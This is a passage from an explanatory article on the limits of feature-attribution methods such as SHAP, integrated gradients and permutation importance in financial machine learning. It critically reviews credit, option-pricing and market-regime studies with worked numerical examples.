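### How SHAP estimates the values

An exact calculation needs v for every set of features. Twenty features form more than a million sets, and the 2020 portfolio network described earlier has 400 inputs. In practice, software estimates the values from a sample of sets or uses a shortcut specific to the type of model.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and several ways to estimate it. Kernel SHAP works on any model. It switches features on and off in many combinations, runs the model on each one, and fits a linear formula to the outputs. The fit gives the most weight to combinations with nearly all features on or nearly all off. If every combination is included, these weights make the formula's coefficients exactly equal to the Shapley values.

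Deep SHAP is faster but works only on neural networks. It compares each unit's activity with its activity on reference inputs and passes the differences back through the layers. A related method, TreeSHAP, calculates exact values for collections of decision trees.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by the conditional convention, but their main approximations assume that features are independent, which amounts to using the interventional one. TreeSHAP offers a version of each. So a reader can't tell from "we used SHAP" whether the shares in the two-input model would be 100% and 0% or 55% and 45%.

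### Integrated gradients, permutation importance and attention

Integrated gradients, another method for neural networks, moves all the inputs together in a straight line from a baseline to today's values. At each step, it records how sensitive the output is to each feature:

share of feature i = (today's value − baseline value) × average sensitivity to feature i along the line

The method measures how much of the total change in output builds up through each feature along the path from the starting point to the input. For the model that returns x1, starting from the averages, it attributes 100% of the change to x1 and 0% to the other feature. The contributions should add up to the change in output, so their sum is a check on the arithmetic. *Deep Model Explainability*, a chapter of an online textbook, applies the method to a network that predicts credit card defaults. With 128 steps, the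 contributions added up to 2.574, against a true change of 2.580. This checks only the total. A different path between the same two points would give the same total but could divide it differently among the features.

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature across the whole dataset. To compute it for volatility, the developer shuffles the volatility values among the months and measures how much worse the forecasts become. The result cannot explain the model's output in a single month. It can also contradict a Shapley share, which measures a feature's effect on the output. If a network learned a chance pattern in volatility, volatility could strongly affect the allocation and have a large Shapley share, while shuffling it would leave out-of-sample accuracy unchanged or even improve it. Like independent draws, shuffling creates unrealistic combinations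 of values when features are correlated.

Some networks combine information from different days or variables by taking a weighted average. The network calculates these weights, called attention weights, afresh for each input. They are positive and sum to 100%, so they look like feature shares. Liang and colleagues mention the Momentum Transformer, a trading network whose developers used attention to judge which variables and dates mattered.

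An attention weight is the share given to one item in a weighted average at one point in the network. The item's effect on the output also depends on its value and on what later layers do with the average. Suppose Monday has a weight of 90% and a value of 0.1, while Tuesday has a weight of 10% and a value of 5. Monday then contributes 0.09 to the average and Tuesday contributes 0.5. If later layers ignore the average, neither day affects the allocation through it.

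### Other choices inside a percentage

Even after choosing a method and a convention for absent features, the developer has other decisions to make, and each can change the percentages.

Every feature share is relative to a baseline. Suppose a lender's risk score rises by one point for each percentage point of a card limit in use and falls by one point for each £1,000 of income. The lender rejects an applicant who earns £40,000 and uses 50% of the limit. Two approved customers have identical scores, but comparing the applicant with each of them gives different shares. The first customer earns £45,000 and uses 30% of the limit, so income accounts for 5 points of the difference in score and card use for 20, which makes the shares 20% and 80%. The second earns £60,000 and uses 45%, so the shares are 80% for income and 20% for card use.

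A baseline of zero is often worse, because a credit limit of zero is unfavorable information about an applicant rather than a lack of information. *Deep Model Explainability* recommends a typical applicant. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prefer an applicant close to the approval threshold, since a rejected customer wants to know where the application fell short. They examined a procedure that a US bank had proposed for choosing the reasons in its rejection letters. The procedure allows a baseline near the threshold, but the bank's own example uses a much stronger applicant.

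Feature shares depend on how features are grouped. Ten measures of momentum with 4% each look unimportant next to a single volatility measure with 20%, although momentum has 40% in total. Adding the shares of related features can also give a different total from treating them as one feature. Suppose a network buys an extra 12 points of bonds only when short-term volatility, long-term volatility and the credit spread are all high. If the developer treats these as three features, each gets 4 points, so the two volatility measures have 8 of the 12 points, or 67%. If the developer treats volatility as one feature, it gets 6 points, or 50%.

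**Signed or absolute values.** Liu and Yang use Deep SHAP and sum up their whole portfolio of N stocks, over the M months the network looks back on, as follows:

contribution of a feature = (1 ÷ N) × (1 ÷ M) × sum over stocks and months of |SHAP value|

The vertical bars remove the minus signs. Liu and Yang's reason is that positive and negative values have the same effect on a portfolio that bets on some stocks rising and others falling. A small invented case shows why they had to do something of the kind:

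| Feature | Effect on stock A | Effect on stock B | Signed average | Absolute average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility | +10 | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| Momentum | +2 | +2 | 2 | 2 |

Signed averaging gives volatility a 0% share and momentum 100%, although volatility moved far more money. With absolute values, the shares are 83% and 17%. Liu and Yang suggest that a manager could use their measure to see how the network will allocate to each factor next month, but the measure drops the signs, so a large value could equally mean a large bet against the factor. Absolute values also stop random errors from cancelling, so a feature with no effect can still get a small share.

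**Averaging over time.** Suppose volatility accounts for 0.9 points of a 1-point change in a quiet month and 2 points of a 20-point change in a crisis month. Its monthly shares are 90% and 10%, which average 50%, but it accounts for only 14% of the total points moved in both months. A risk manager probably cares more about the 14%, since most of the money moved during the crisis.

### What a correct total can hide

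Shapley values always add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, but they are not a complete account of the decision, because very different models can produce the same values. For example, suppose one model multiplies its two inputs and another averages them. If both inputs equal 1 and the baseline is zero, both models return 1 and each input gets a 50% share. But if one input drops to zero, the first model's output falls to 0 and the second's falls only to 0.5.

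Shanklin and colleagues show how this could mislead a rejected borrower. In their example, a short credit history and heavy card use together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, regardless of the other features. The Shapley formula splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each feature, so a letter with room for two reasons would name missed payments and recent applications. Yet correcting the card-use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either feature named in the letter. If the card-use figure was wrong, the borrower would have no reason to check it.

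Ranking features by the effect of changing each one alone doesn't solve the problem. If a penalty of 4 applies when at least one of two features is bad, and both are, fixing only one leaves the penalty at 4. Each feature would therefore seem irrelevant, while the Shapley formula gives each a share of 2.

Some methods give pairs of features their own scores, which would reveal joint effects like these. But the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten features to 79,800 for 400, and an effect can involve three or more features. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) reports tests in which SHAP did better than the alternatives, but every method became less accurate as the models contained more interactions.

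A share also doesn't show what would happen if the feature changed. For a linear model with the interventional convention, the Shapley value is

coefficient × (today's value − average value)

If a fund buys 2 points of bonds for every point of volatility above an average of 15%, volatility has a share of zero when it is exactly 15%, even though a one-point rise would move 2% of the fund into bonds. When volatility is 12%, its contribution is −6 points, which is easy to misread as meaning that higher volatility reduces the bond holding. In the two-input example, x2 has a conditional share of 45%, but changing x2 alone would have no effect.

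### When methods disagree

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, applied SHAP and LIME to a model trained on a public set of 32,581 loan applications. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three. LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, ranked eleventh in SHAP. The rank correlation across the eight shared features was 0.52, which is too low to rule out chance with so few features. The system averaged the two sets of scores to get a consensus, but Pratama and Tseng concluded that averaging such different rankings produces a third ranking rather than a consensus.

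They also found that income, which ranked third in importance by SHAP, had its more common sign for only 53 of the 100 applicants they examined. They regard this as a warning against general statements about income and risk. The mixed signs don't necessarily mean that the model is inconsistent, because by the formula above, even a linear model gives income one sign for people above the average and the opposite sign for people below it.

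Feature shares also depend on the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models with matching predictions 93,510 times across 24 datasets. Tree-based and linear models had systematically different feature shares under both SHAP and LIME. Models can make the same predictions from different features. If x1 and x2 were always equal, a model that returns x1 and a model that returns x2 would make the same predictions on all real data but have opposite interventional shares. Pratama and Tseng found much closer agreement among the five models combined in their system, which shared 8.6 of their top ten features on average. Four of those five were collections of decision trees, so this agreement is weak evidence that other types of model would give the same shares.

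*XALIGN* (2026) compared TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME and found that they sometimes disagreed even on whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. Likely reasons include curved decision boundaries, interactions between features and a lack of similar cases in the data. The paper treats agreement between methods as a practical sign that an explanation is robust. That is a reasonable first check, but methods that share an assumption can make the same error. Kernel SHAP and LIME, for example, both commonly alter features without regard to the correlations between them.

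Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* uses the example of a model that multiplies its two inputs, both equal to 1. Starting from a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives 50% and 50%. Starting from (1, 0), it gives 0% and 100%, because only the second input changes. Both results are correct for their baselines. To separate this kind of disagreement from estimation error, a developer can repeat the calculation with the same settings and a new random sample. If the shares change a lot, the estimate is too noisy to use.

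### Stating the question

Chen and colleagues argue against abandoning feature shares because of these problems, since each convention is meaningful in the right context. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reaches a similar position by accepting that no method is free of assumptions. On this view, "volatility 45%" is flawed because it omits the baseline and the treatment of absent features. A better line would be "Compared with the average month since 2006, and with absent features drawn independently, volatility accounts for 9 of the 20 extra points in bonds." A validator could recompute that figure, and a manager would be less likely to mistake it for a forecast of what happens when volatility rises. Setting the wording in advance also makes it harder for a developer to try several conventions and report the most flattering result.

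Liang and colleagues used a precisely defined measure of feature influence to improve a neural network's trading performance. They estimated how much each feature added to a portfolio's Sharpe ratio after trading costs, and checked their fast approximation against direct estimates of the Shapley values. For the neural network, the correlation was about 0.90. They then increased the influence of features that had helped and reduced the influence of those that had hurt, using only information from before each trading period and without retraining the network. The network's Sharpe ratio after costs rose from 0.58 to 0.83. Most of the gain came from trading less, as average daily turnover fell from 26.7% to 13.0% of the portfolio.

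## How accurate feature shares are on financial problems

A validator can recompute a feature share once the developer has stated the baseline and how they handled absent features, but this only confirms the arithmetic. To check whether the shares are accurate, researchers need a known right answer, which real financial data don't include. Some researchers therefore simulate data whose causes they know, and others choose a problem where theory indicates which inputs should matter. A weaker check is to retrain a model many times and see whether its shares stay the same.

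### Simulated markets with known causes

*Causal Pitfalls of Feature Attributions in Financial Machine Learning Models* (2025) simulated three tasks: forecasting share returns, predicting loan defaults and detecting fraud. In each, two features cause the outcome. The returns data also contain three features that move with returns only because hidden factors, such as market sentiment, drive both. The loan data contain two proxies for social and economic conditions, and the fraud data contain two consequences of fraud, such as a locked account.

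The study trained two kinds of neural network and XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. XGBoost has its own built-in importance measure, based on how much each feature reduced the training error. The published scores for individual explanation methods cover only XGBoost. They give the percentage of the two top-ranked features that were real causes:

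| Method | Returns | Loans | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in importance | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SHAP | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 41% | 50% | 50% |
| Random order (expected) | 40% | 50% | 50% |

The last row follows from the share of features that are causes, which is two of five in the returns data and two of four in each of the others. Integrated gradients did no better than chance, but this is not evidence against using it on networks. A decision tree's output changes in jumps, so its sensitivity to a tiny change in a feature, which integrated gradients averages, is zero almost everywhere. Two simpler gradient methods had exactly the same scores.

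The gap between SHAP and built-in importance is also hard to interpret because the two scores were calculated differently. Built-in importance produces one ranking for the whole model, which can only score 0%, 50% or 100% when there are two causes. SHAP's 98% must be an average over many rankings, presumably one per prediction, so SHAP's test was harder.

The composite score that the study uses to compare tasks mostly reflects the task and is weak evidence of how faithful the explanations are. The best method scored −24.1 on the returns task and −32.4 on the other two tasks. Integrated gradients, which did no better than guessing, scored almost the same, with −24.3 on returns and −32.6 on the others. The study nonetheless concludes from the higher scores on returns that explanations were most faithful there. All the results come from a single random seed, the number that fixes a program's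 random choices.

### Whether finding causes is a fair test

Suppose a model detects fraud by checking whether the account is locked. A faithful explanation must give the lock a large share, but this test would count that as an error. A program that ignored the model and always printed the two known causes would score 100%. As in the earlier loan simulation, a low score could mean either that the model doesn't rely on the causes or that the explanation doesn't describe the model.

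The test is fair to anyone who reads feature shares as causes, and Ragodos and colleagues' review of business papers suggests that this reading is tempting. SHAP's ratio of causal to non-causal contributions was 4.0 on returns and 3.2 on fraud, so the consequences of fraud received a substantial share even with only four features.

Such a share can still be useful. A bank locks an account after it suspects fraud, so the lock cannot help it decide whether to approve the original payment. A large share for the lock would show the developer that the training data contain information from the future. The explanation has to be faithful to the model to reveal this, because a method that reported only true causes would hide the problem.

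### Option pricing, where theory supplies the answer

An option is a right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price, called the strike, on a set date, called the maturity. The Heston model, often used to price options, assumes that an asset's volatility moves randomly but tends to return to a long-run level. Its five parameters are the starting variance (volatility squared), the long-run variance, the speed at which the variance moves back to its long-run level, the volatility of the variance itself, and the correlation between the variance and the asset's price.

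Calibration means finding the model parameters that reproduce a set of option prices. In *Interpretability in deep learning for finance*, Brigo, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained networks to do this on simulated data. They drew 10,000 random sets of parameters and used the Heston model to price 88 options for each set, one for each combination of 11 strikes and 8 maturities from 0.1 to 2 years. The networks received each price as an implied volatility, which is the volatility that a simpler standard formula would need to give the same price. The researchers trained the networks on 8,500 cases and tested them on the other 1,500.

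According to theory, the starting variance should matter most for options with short maturities and strikes near the asset's current price, and the long-run variance for options with long maturities. The correlation and the volatility of the variance should mainly affect options with strikes far from the current price, especially at short maturities.

Brigo and colleagues averaged the absolute Shapley values over the test cases. For a fully connected network, in which every unit receives the output of every unit in the previous layer, the top-ranked options matched theory for all five parameters. The match was worse for a convolutional network, which scans small patches of the grid and is common in image recognition. For example, options with long maturities were among the top-ranked for the starting variance. The convolutional network was also less accurate, with an average error of 6.47%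 on the starting variance, compared with 1.07% for the fully connected one. The shares that don't match theory may therefore accurately describe how a worse model works.

They also tried the local methods LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. The last two pass credit for the output back through the network's layers. LIME's top options showed no pattern and could change when the researchers reran it. In KeAi's *Interpretability in deep learning for finance* (2026), the publisher's announcement of the journal version, Brigo says local methods were often "unstable or financially unintuitive", while Shapley values consistently agreed with the model's known behaviour.

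That comparison was uneven because the researchers calculated Shapley values for each parameter separately but applied DeepLIFT and relevance propagation to all five parameters combined, for which theory makes no clear prediction. When they combined the Shapley values too, the ten most important options for the fully connected network all had short maturities, close to the DeepLIFT and relevance propagation results. They also judged the match with theory by eye, without a score.

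Options with similar strikes and maturities have similar implied volatilities, so the 88 inputs are highly correlated. The researchers removed these correlations before training the fully connected network, but not the convolutional one. SHAP's usual approximations assume independent features, so the correlations may have distorted the convolutional network's shares, which would also affect the comparison between the two networks.

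Yuan, Brigo and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Interpretability for Rough Volatility*, repeated the exercise on the rough Heston model, which has a more jagged volatility path and a sixth parameter. This time they applied DeepLIFT to each parameter separately, and the local methods broadly agreed with SHAP. But for the long-run variance, DeepLIFT gave more weight to long maturities, as theory predicts, while SHAP gave more weight to relatively short ones. The earlier conclusion that global methods are better therefore seems to depend on how the researchers set up the comparison.

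Yuan and colleagues had some reason to expect that options with strikes near the current price would matter most, but the most important ones had strikes far below it. They then pointed to research showing that implied volatility is unusually steep in that region of the rough Heston model. This may well be the right explanation, but the example shows that a theoretical benchmark can leave a lot of room for interpretation. The test is stronger when researchers write down the expected ranking beforehand.

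### Retraining on the same customers

A bank that retrains a credit model would hope that the explanations stay similar if the predictions barely change. In the Bank of England staff paper *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation*, Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do, using data on 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card customers, 22% of whom defaulted. They trained many networks on the same data, varying the random seed, learning rate, number of units and other settings, and explained each network's predictions with Deep SHAP.

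The most recent repayment status was the most important feature in 34% of the networks, but the least important in another 34%. The customer's sex was the most important feature in 9% of them (12% according to another passage). Kumar and colleagues warn that a developer could train many equally accurate networks and submit the one whose explanation is most likely to satisfy the bank's reviewers.

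They also measured the similarity of every pair of networks:

similarity = 100 × (largest difference − this pair's difference) ÷ (largest difference − smallest difference)

After adjustment for differences in settings, similarity averaged 52.8 for explanations and 73.9 for predictions. The researchers scaled each measure separately, using its own largest and smallest differences, so these averages can't show that explanations varied more than predictions. Even if all the explanations were almost identical, the least similar pair would still score 0. Changing the seed reduced similarity by 8.3 points for predictions and 3.9 for explanations.

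The reversals in the rankings are more striking, but they also may not mean the feature shares are inaccurate. The networks were about 78% to 80% accurate, and predicting "no default" for everyone would be 77.9% accurate on this dataset. Some of the networks may have learned very little, in which case there was no stable pattern to explain.

The paper also reports that features' contributions often switched from positive to negative. If the researchers averaged signed Shapley values over all customers, the contributions would largely cancel (completely, in a linear model with the same customers as the baseline), so the sign of the average may be mostly noise. Ranking features by signed values would also put a feature with a large negative average last, even though it had a strong effect.

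Kumar and colleagues used logistic regression, a weighted sum of the features converted to a probability, as a benchmark. Its coefficients hardly changed between versions, which is unsurprising because the training problem has a single best solution that any solving method should reach. If the data contained a spurious association, the coefficients would reproduce it just as consistently.

Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, got a much more reassuring result from the same customer data. They trained 100 XGBoost models that differed only in their random seed and ranked the features in each by total absolute SHAP value. The credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other 4. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among rankings from 0 to 1, was 0.98.

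Part of this agreement was easy to achieve. Lin and Wang had split categories such as repayment status into separate yes-or-no features, making 79 in total, and some of these applied to very few customers. The feature that came last in all 100 models applied to two of the 30,000 customers. Agreement was much weaker in the middle of the ranking. One feature, whether the customer was carrying a balance over in August 2005, had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. A developer choosing among these 100 models could hardly hide the importance of the credit limit, but could make this feature look either fairly important or negligible.

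These two studies don't establish that trees give stable explanations and networks don't, because they also differed in how they summarised SHAP values, grouped the features and varied the settings. A fair comparison would apply the same absolute measure to networks that differ only in their seed. Neither study shows whether explanations for individual customers are stable, which matters because lenders need them for rejection letters. The main reason for one customer's rejection can change even if the overall feature ranking stays the same.

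### Overlapping features in credit data

Simulated credit data allow a more direct check on accuracy than retraining does. Alonso and Carbó (2022), in *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions*, generated datasets in which they set the importance of each feature. They trained XGBoost and deep networks to predict default, then compared the SHAP and permutation importance scores with the true importance of each feature, in both rank and size.

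SHAP was generally more accurate than permutation importance, especially for XGBoost, but the accuracy of both methods varied a lot with the dataset and the model. The difference may partly reflect what they measure. Permutation importance measured how much shuffling a feature reduced the model's ability to rank defaulters above other borrowers, and a feature can alter many predicted probabilities without much changing how the model ranks borrowers.

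The simulated features had low correlations, which suits both methods, but real credit features are more correlated. Alonso and Carbó reply that lenders usually prepare their data first, for example by treating a group of correlated features as one. This would help where the groups are clear, but income, credit limit and spending may all be correlated without forming an obvious group.

*Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) shows that duplicating a feature can lower its importance score. The researchers took German data on 1,000 borrowers, made three copies of the most important feature and recalculated the scores. The feature still ranked first, but its wide lead became narrow because the copies took part of its credit without adding any information. A lender that records nearly the same fact in several ways could therefore make that fact look less important than it is.

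García-Céspedes, Alias-Carrascosa and Moreno (2025) compared two versions of SHAP on a real credit database, one that draws absent features independently and one that uses the paths that past cases took through the decision trees. The two versions gave very similar results even with correlated features, so the sharp disagreement in the earlier two-input example may be uncommon in credit portfolios. But the second version only approximates conditional draws, so this agreement doesn't settle the choice between the two conventions.

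García-Céspedes and colleagues are more concerned that a customer's explanation depends on the other customers. If a bank buys a portfolio of richer customers, for example, the average income in the baseline rises, and a low income can account for more of an existing applicant's score, even though neither the applicant nor the model has changed. A bank can avoid this by keeping the baseline fixed, but then it has to decide when the baseline is out of date.

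The best method also varies with the data and the criterion. LIME was erratic on the Heston model, but *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found it the most stable method on the German credit data, while SHAP scored best on consistency. LIME and SHAP shared only six of their top ten features. A bank therefore can't choose a method from a general ranking and assume that its feature shares will be accurate on the bank's own portfolio.

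### From strong signals to return forecasts

The experiments with the most encouraging results had unusually predictable targets. On the simulated returns data, XGBoost reached an R² of 0.95, while forecasts of real returns usually score close to 0. In the Heston experiment, the parameters fully determined the option prices. A model trained on such data can come close to the true relationship, so an explanation that is faithful to the model will also be roughly right about the data.

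Kumar and colleagues also tested networks on the real returns of 75 large British companies from 2001 to 2019. The networks, which retain information from one day to the next, forecast daily returns in a calm period (2005 to 2006) and in the financial crisis (July 2007 to December 2008). Shares in the housebuilder Barratt were the most important feature in 12% of the networks and the least important in 31%. Changing the seed made explanations 6 to 8 points less similar and predictions 1 to 4 points less similar, the reverse of the credit result.

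The caution about separate scales applies here too. Networks that find little signal may also agree because they all forecast returns close to the average. The pattern also differed between the two periods. When the researchers linked networks whose outputs were strongly correlated, they found more links between explanations than between predictions before the crisis, and fewer during it.

A simple calculation shows why weak signals are a problem even when the explanation method makes no errors. Suppose two uncorrelated features are equally important, and a linear formula estimates their effects from n observations. If everything is scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the typical error in each coefficient is about

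√((1 − R²) ÷ n)

where R² is the proportion of variation that the two features really explain. Twenty years of monthly data give 240 observations:

| | R² = 0.95 | R² = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| True coefficient of each feature | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Typical error | 0.014 | 0.064 |
| Shares if one coefficient is too high by the typical error and the other too low | 51% and 49% | 95% and 5% |

The true shares are 50% and 50% in both cases. SHAP would correctly report 95% and 5% for the second formula, because the formula relies that heavily on the first feature. Refitting the formula to the same data would give the same shares every time, so they would be stable and faithful to the formula but badly wrong about the market. A correlation of 0.9 between the features would make the typical error about 2.3 times as large.

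More data help. With 4,420 observations, the number of trading days in the British data, the same calculation gives feature shares of 61% and 39%, although daily returns are usually even harder to forecast than monthly ones. Pooling many companies also adds observations, but stocks tend to rise and fall together, so another company adds less information than another independent month would. Training a deep network requires estimating far more than two coefficients, and the market may change while the data accumulate. Liang and colleagues found that yearly feature contributions were rarely significant, which is consistent with these difficulties.

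The settings that work best for an explanation method on simulated data may not work best on real data. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) used deletion tests to compare baselines. Averaging over the whole dataset worked best on simulated data with independent features, but on real credit-card defaults the best baseline was one chosen to make the network's output neutral between the two answers. A fund that selects its explanation method on simulated returns should therefore simulate realistic noise and correlations, since the method that works best in a much more predictable market may not work best in its own.

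## Whether market regime labels explain what a model does

The line printed by the invented network begins with "bear regime". That regime is the output of a statistical model, so nobody can look it up as they would a closing price. What the label explains depends on how that model works and on whether and how the network that moves the money uses the label.

### How a hidden Markov model labels a day

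Researchers often produce regime labels with a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the market is always in one of a few unobservable states, each with its own distribution of returns. Each day, the market stays in its state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The economist James Hamilton brought this approach to the study of business cycles in 1989.

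Suppose a model has two states, "calm" and "bear". Daily returns average zero in both, but their standard deviation is 1% in the calm state and 2.5% in the bear state. Each state has a 95% chance of continuing the next day, so it lasts 20 days on average. At yesterday's close, the probability of being in the bear state was 10%.

The calculation starts by allowing for a change of state overnight:

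0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.14

Then prices fall by 3%. The normal (bell-shaped) curve gives the likelihood of that fall in each state, leaving out a constant that cancels later:

likelihood = exp(−return² ÷ (2 × volatility²)) ÷ volatility

This comes to 0.0111 for the calm state and 0.1947 for the bear state, so the fall is about 17.5 times as likely in the bear state. Weighting each likelihood by the probability of its state gives the new bear probability:

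(0.14 × 0.1947) ÷ (0.14 × 0.1947 + 0.86 × 0.0111) = 0.74

A rise of 3% would also have produced 74%, because both averages are zero and the formula squares the return. The name "bear" is therefore misleading: it suggests losses, but the state describes large moves in either direction.

### Labels made with hindsight

The next day, prices move by only 0.2%, which is about 2.5 times as likely in the calm state. The same steps give a bear probability of 51% for that second day. But states tend to persist, so the quiet day is also evidence about the day before. To revise the first day's figure, we multiply each state's probability by the likelihood of the second day's move in a market that starts from that state:

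bear: 0.74 × (0.95 × 0.399 + 0.05 × 0.980) = 0.317

calm: 0.26 × (0.95 × 0.980 + 0.05 × 0.399) = 0.247

The revised bear probability for the first day is 0.317 ÷ (0.317 + 0.247), or 56%.

The 74% is a filtered probability, meaning it uses data only up to the day in question. The 56% is a smoothed probability, which also uses later data. *ASRI* (2026), which presents a risk index for cryptocurrency markets, uses smoothed probabilities to describe past regimes because they are more accurate, but recommends filtered ones for live use.

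A fund that sold shares on the day of the fall acted on the 74%. The 56% can't have been a reason for the sale, because nobody could have calculated it yet. Smoothing can also make a late warning look early when a chart shows smoothed labels beside the fund's trades. Smoothed labels calculated after a crash may switch to "bear" several days earlier than the filtered labels did.

Hindsight can also enter through the model's settings. Suppose a developer estimates the two volatilities from data up to 2026 and then calculates filtered probabilities for 2008. Each day's calculation uses only past returns, but the definition of "bear" comes partly from later crises. *Source Exclusion in Regime-Gated Forecasting* (2026) and *Frequency Structure of AMM Liquidity Pools* (2026) both warn about this. Allain and Kogelbauer (2026), in *Anchored Identification of Market Regimes for Dynamic Asset Allocation*,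 avoid it by refitting their models every month using only earlier observations.

### How many states, and what to call them

Market data do not determine the number of states. An extra state can always fit past data at least as well, so researchers add a penalty for complexity. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion, where the lowest score wins:

BIC = (number of adjustable values) × ln(number of observations) − 2 × ln(likelihood of the data)

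Boukardagha instead reviews the number of states regularly, choosing the number that scores best at predicting recent days after a penalty is subtracted. Either method can find an efficient description of the data, but states that describe the data well may be useless for a particular decision.

*Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (Chen and Hybinette, 2026) presents a detector for manipulation of Indian index options and tests it on 209 trading days, ten of which a regulator had identified as manipulated. The criterion selected four market regimes, which differed clearly in volatility. Without regimes, the detector flagged 41 days, including all ten that the regulator had identified. Using a separate detector for each regime flagged 26 days and missed three of those ten. Weighting the detector's scores by the regime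 probabilities gave the same recall and number of alerts as using no regimes.

These results also show how the F1 score works. Precision is the proportion of flagged days that were right, and recall is the proportion of true cases that were flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The original detector had a precision of 10 ÷ 41, or 24%, and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 0.39. The version with separate detectors had 27% and 70%, which also gives 0.39. A regulator might well care about the three missed days, but the F1 scores are nearly identical. (Some of the "false" alarms may also be manipulation that the regulator never identified.)

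A hidden Markov model produces numbered states, which people name afterwards. To test how this naming can go wrong, Allain and Kogelbauer used twelve monthly indicators, described four regimes (Crisis, Inflation, Expansion and Fragile), and used a standard algorithm to match each fitted state to the description it most resembled. In one type of model, recessions were more frequent in the state labelled "Fragile" than in the one labelled "Crisis".

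Refitting can also change what a state contains. A state that at first covers months of widening credit spreads may later include months of rising commodity prices. If the developer keeps calling it "Crisis", the fund will keep buying government bonds in months when commodities might have been the better choice.

Allain and Kogelbauer addressed this by labeling the regime of 14 well-known months for the algorithm, such as October 2008 as Crisis. This raised one model's Sharpe ratio from 0.98 to 1.19 under the same allocation rule. Each labeled month entered the estimation only a year after its date, but they chose the months in hindsight, so some of the improvement may come from knowing how those episodes turned out. Under their rule, the portfolio also held government bonds in both Crisis and Fragile, so confusing those two regimes would have misled a reader of the labels without changing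 the portfolio.

### When the label selects the trade

In Boukardagha's system, the regime probabilities feed directly into the expected returns that the optimiser uses. Suppose shares have an expected annual return of 12% in a good regime and −20% in a bad one. If the probability of the bad regime rises from 10% to 20%, the expected return on shares falls from 8.8% to 5.6%. The lower return favours selling shares, and anyone can trace the sale to the change in probability. This explanation is about as faithful to the mechanism as an explanation can be.

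The numbers attached to the regime produce the trade, however, and the name plays no part. Boukardagha named five regimes from how the assets performed in them during the test period. The "equity stress" regime covers 14 days, in which US shares had an annualised Sharpe ratio of −2.28. A rough standard error for such a ratio is

√(252 ÷ number of days)

which is 4.2 for 14 days, so the figure could easily be chance. The name also can't explain the trades made on those days, because it depends on returns that came afterwards. A better source would be the expected returns and risks that the optimiser was using at the time.

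The system keeps its regimes consistent by assigning each newly fitted state to the nearest of six stored templates. As published, the rule has no maximum distance, so a new kind of market would still get an old regime's label. The templates also move gradually towards the states assigned to them. If a template moved 1% of the way each day, for example, half of its original content would be gone after about 69 days.

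The test does not settle whether the regimes improve the portfolio. The system's Sharpe ratio was 2.18, against 1.59 for an equal split among the five assets, but the test lasted only 680 days, so each ratio has a standard error of about 0.6. The system held an average of 0.4% in oil, against 20% for the equal split, so some of its advantage may come from avoiding a volatile asset. Comparing it with a fixed portfolio that has the same average holdings would show what switching between regimes added. Boukardagha also writes that the strategy gained on more than 58% of days in every regime, but his table gives 55.9% for the most common one.

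### RegimeFolio and its economic relationships

*RegimeFolio*, Zhang and colleagues' system that sorts days by the VIX, also uses its label to select the trade. It trains a separate forecasting model for each combination of volatility regime and industry sector, and the day's regime determines which models run. When the researchers removed the regimes, total return fell from 137% to 89%.

They also calculated SHAP feature shares in each regime. The share of momentum features fell from 34% in the low-volatility regime to 9% in the high-volatility regime, while the share of volatility features rose from 9% to 46%. They interpreted this to mean that trends persist in calm markets and risk dominates in a crisis, and concluded that their models had captured "genuine economic relationships rather than spurious correlations".

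The same pattern could appear if the models had learned an identical formula in all regimes. Suppose each point of the VIX always moves the forecast by one unit, and momentum contributes four units. In calm markets, the VIX might be 2 points from its average, so volatility accounts for 2 of the 6 units, or 33%. In volatile markets, it might be 8 points away, so volatility accounts for 8 of the 12 units, or 67%. The share doubles because the VIX varies more, even though its relationship to the forecast is unchanged. Zhang and colleagues put features on a common scale within each regime, but this doesn't remove the effect, because the coefficient on the rescaled VIX is then larger in volatile markets.

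As with Raj's allocation network, a large share doesn't rule out a spurious correlation. It would be better to write down the expected pattern in advance and check it on new data. The researchers could also repeat the analysis on placebo regimes, made by shifting the real labels by a year or two. If the placebo regimes produced equally plausible explanations, the original explanation would be poor evidence of an economic relationship.

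The published shares also don't match the models as described. "Fundamental ratios" account for 18% to 23%, but the list of inputs contains no company fundamentals. "Sector indicators" account for 11% to 18%. If these are the sector labels, they are constant in any model that covers a single sector, so their Shapley values should be zero in that model.

The results also show signs of hindsight. Zhang and colleagues trained the models on data from 2020 to 2023, but the headline results cover 2020 to 2024, so four of the five years are in-sample. They state that they calculated the VIX cut-offs from the previous 252 days, but they report exactly 420 days in each regime. Cut-offs based on the whole period would produce equal groups automatically, while rolling cut-offs would do so only by coincidence. The high-volatility return is also inconsistent, at 39.0% in a table and 8.9% in the text.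 The regimes may still help, but these results can't establish that, and the feature shares can't establish that the relationships are genuine.

### When the label sits beside the model

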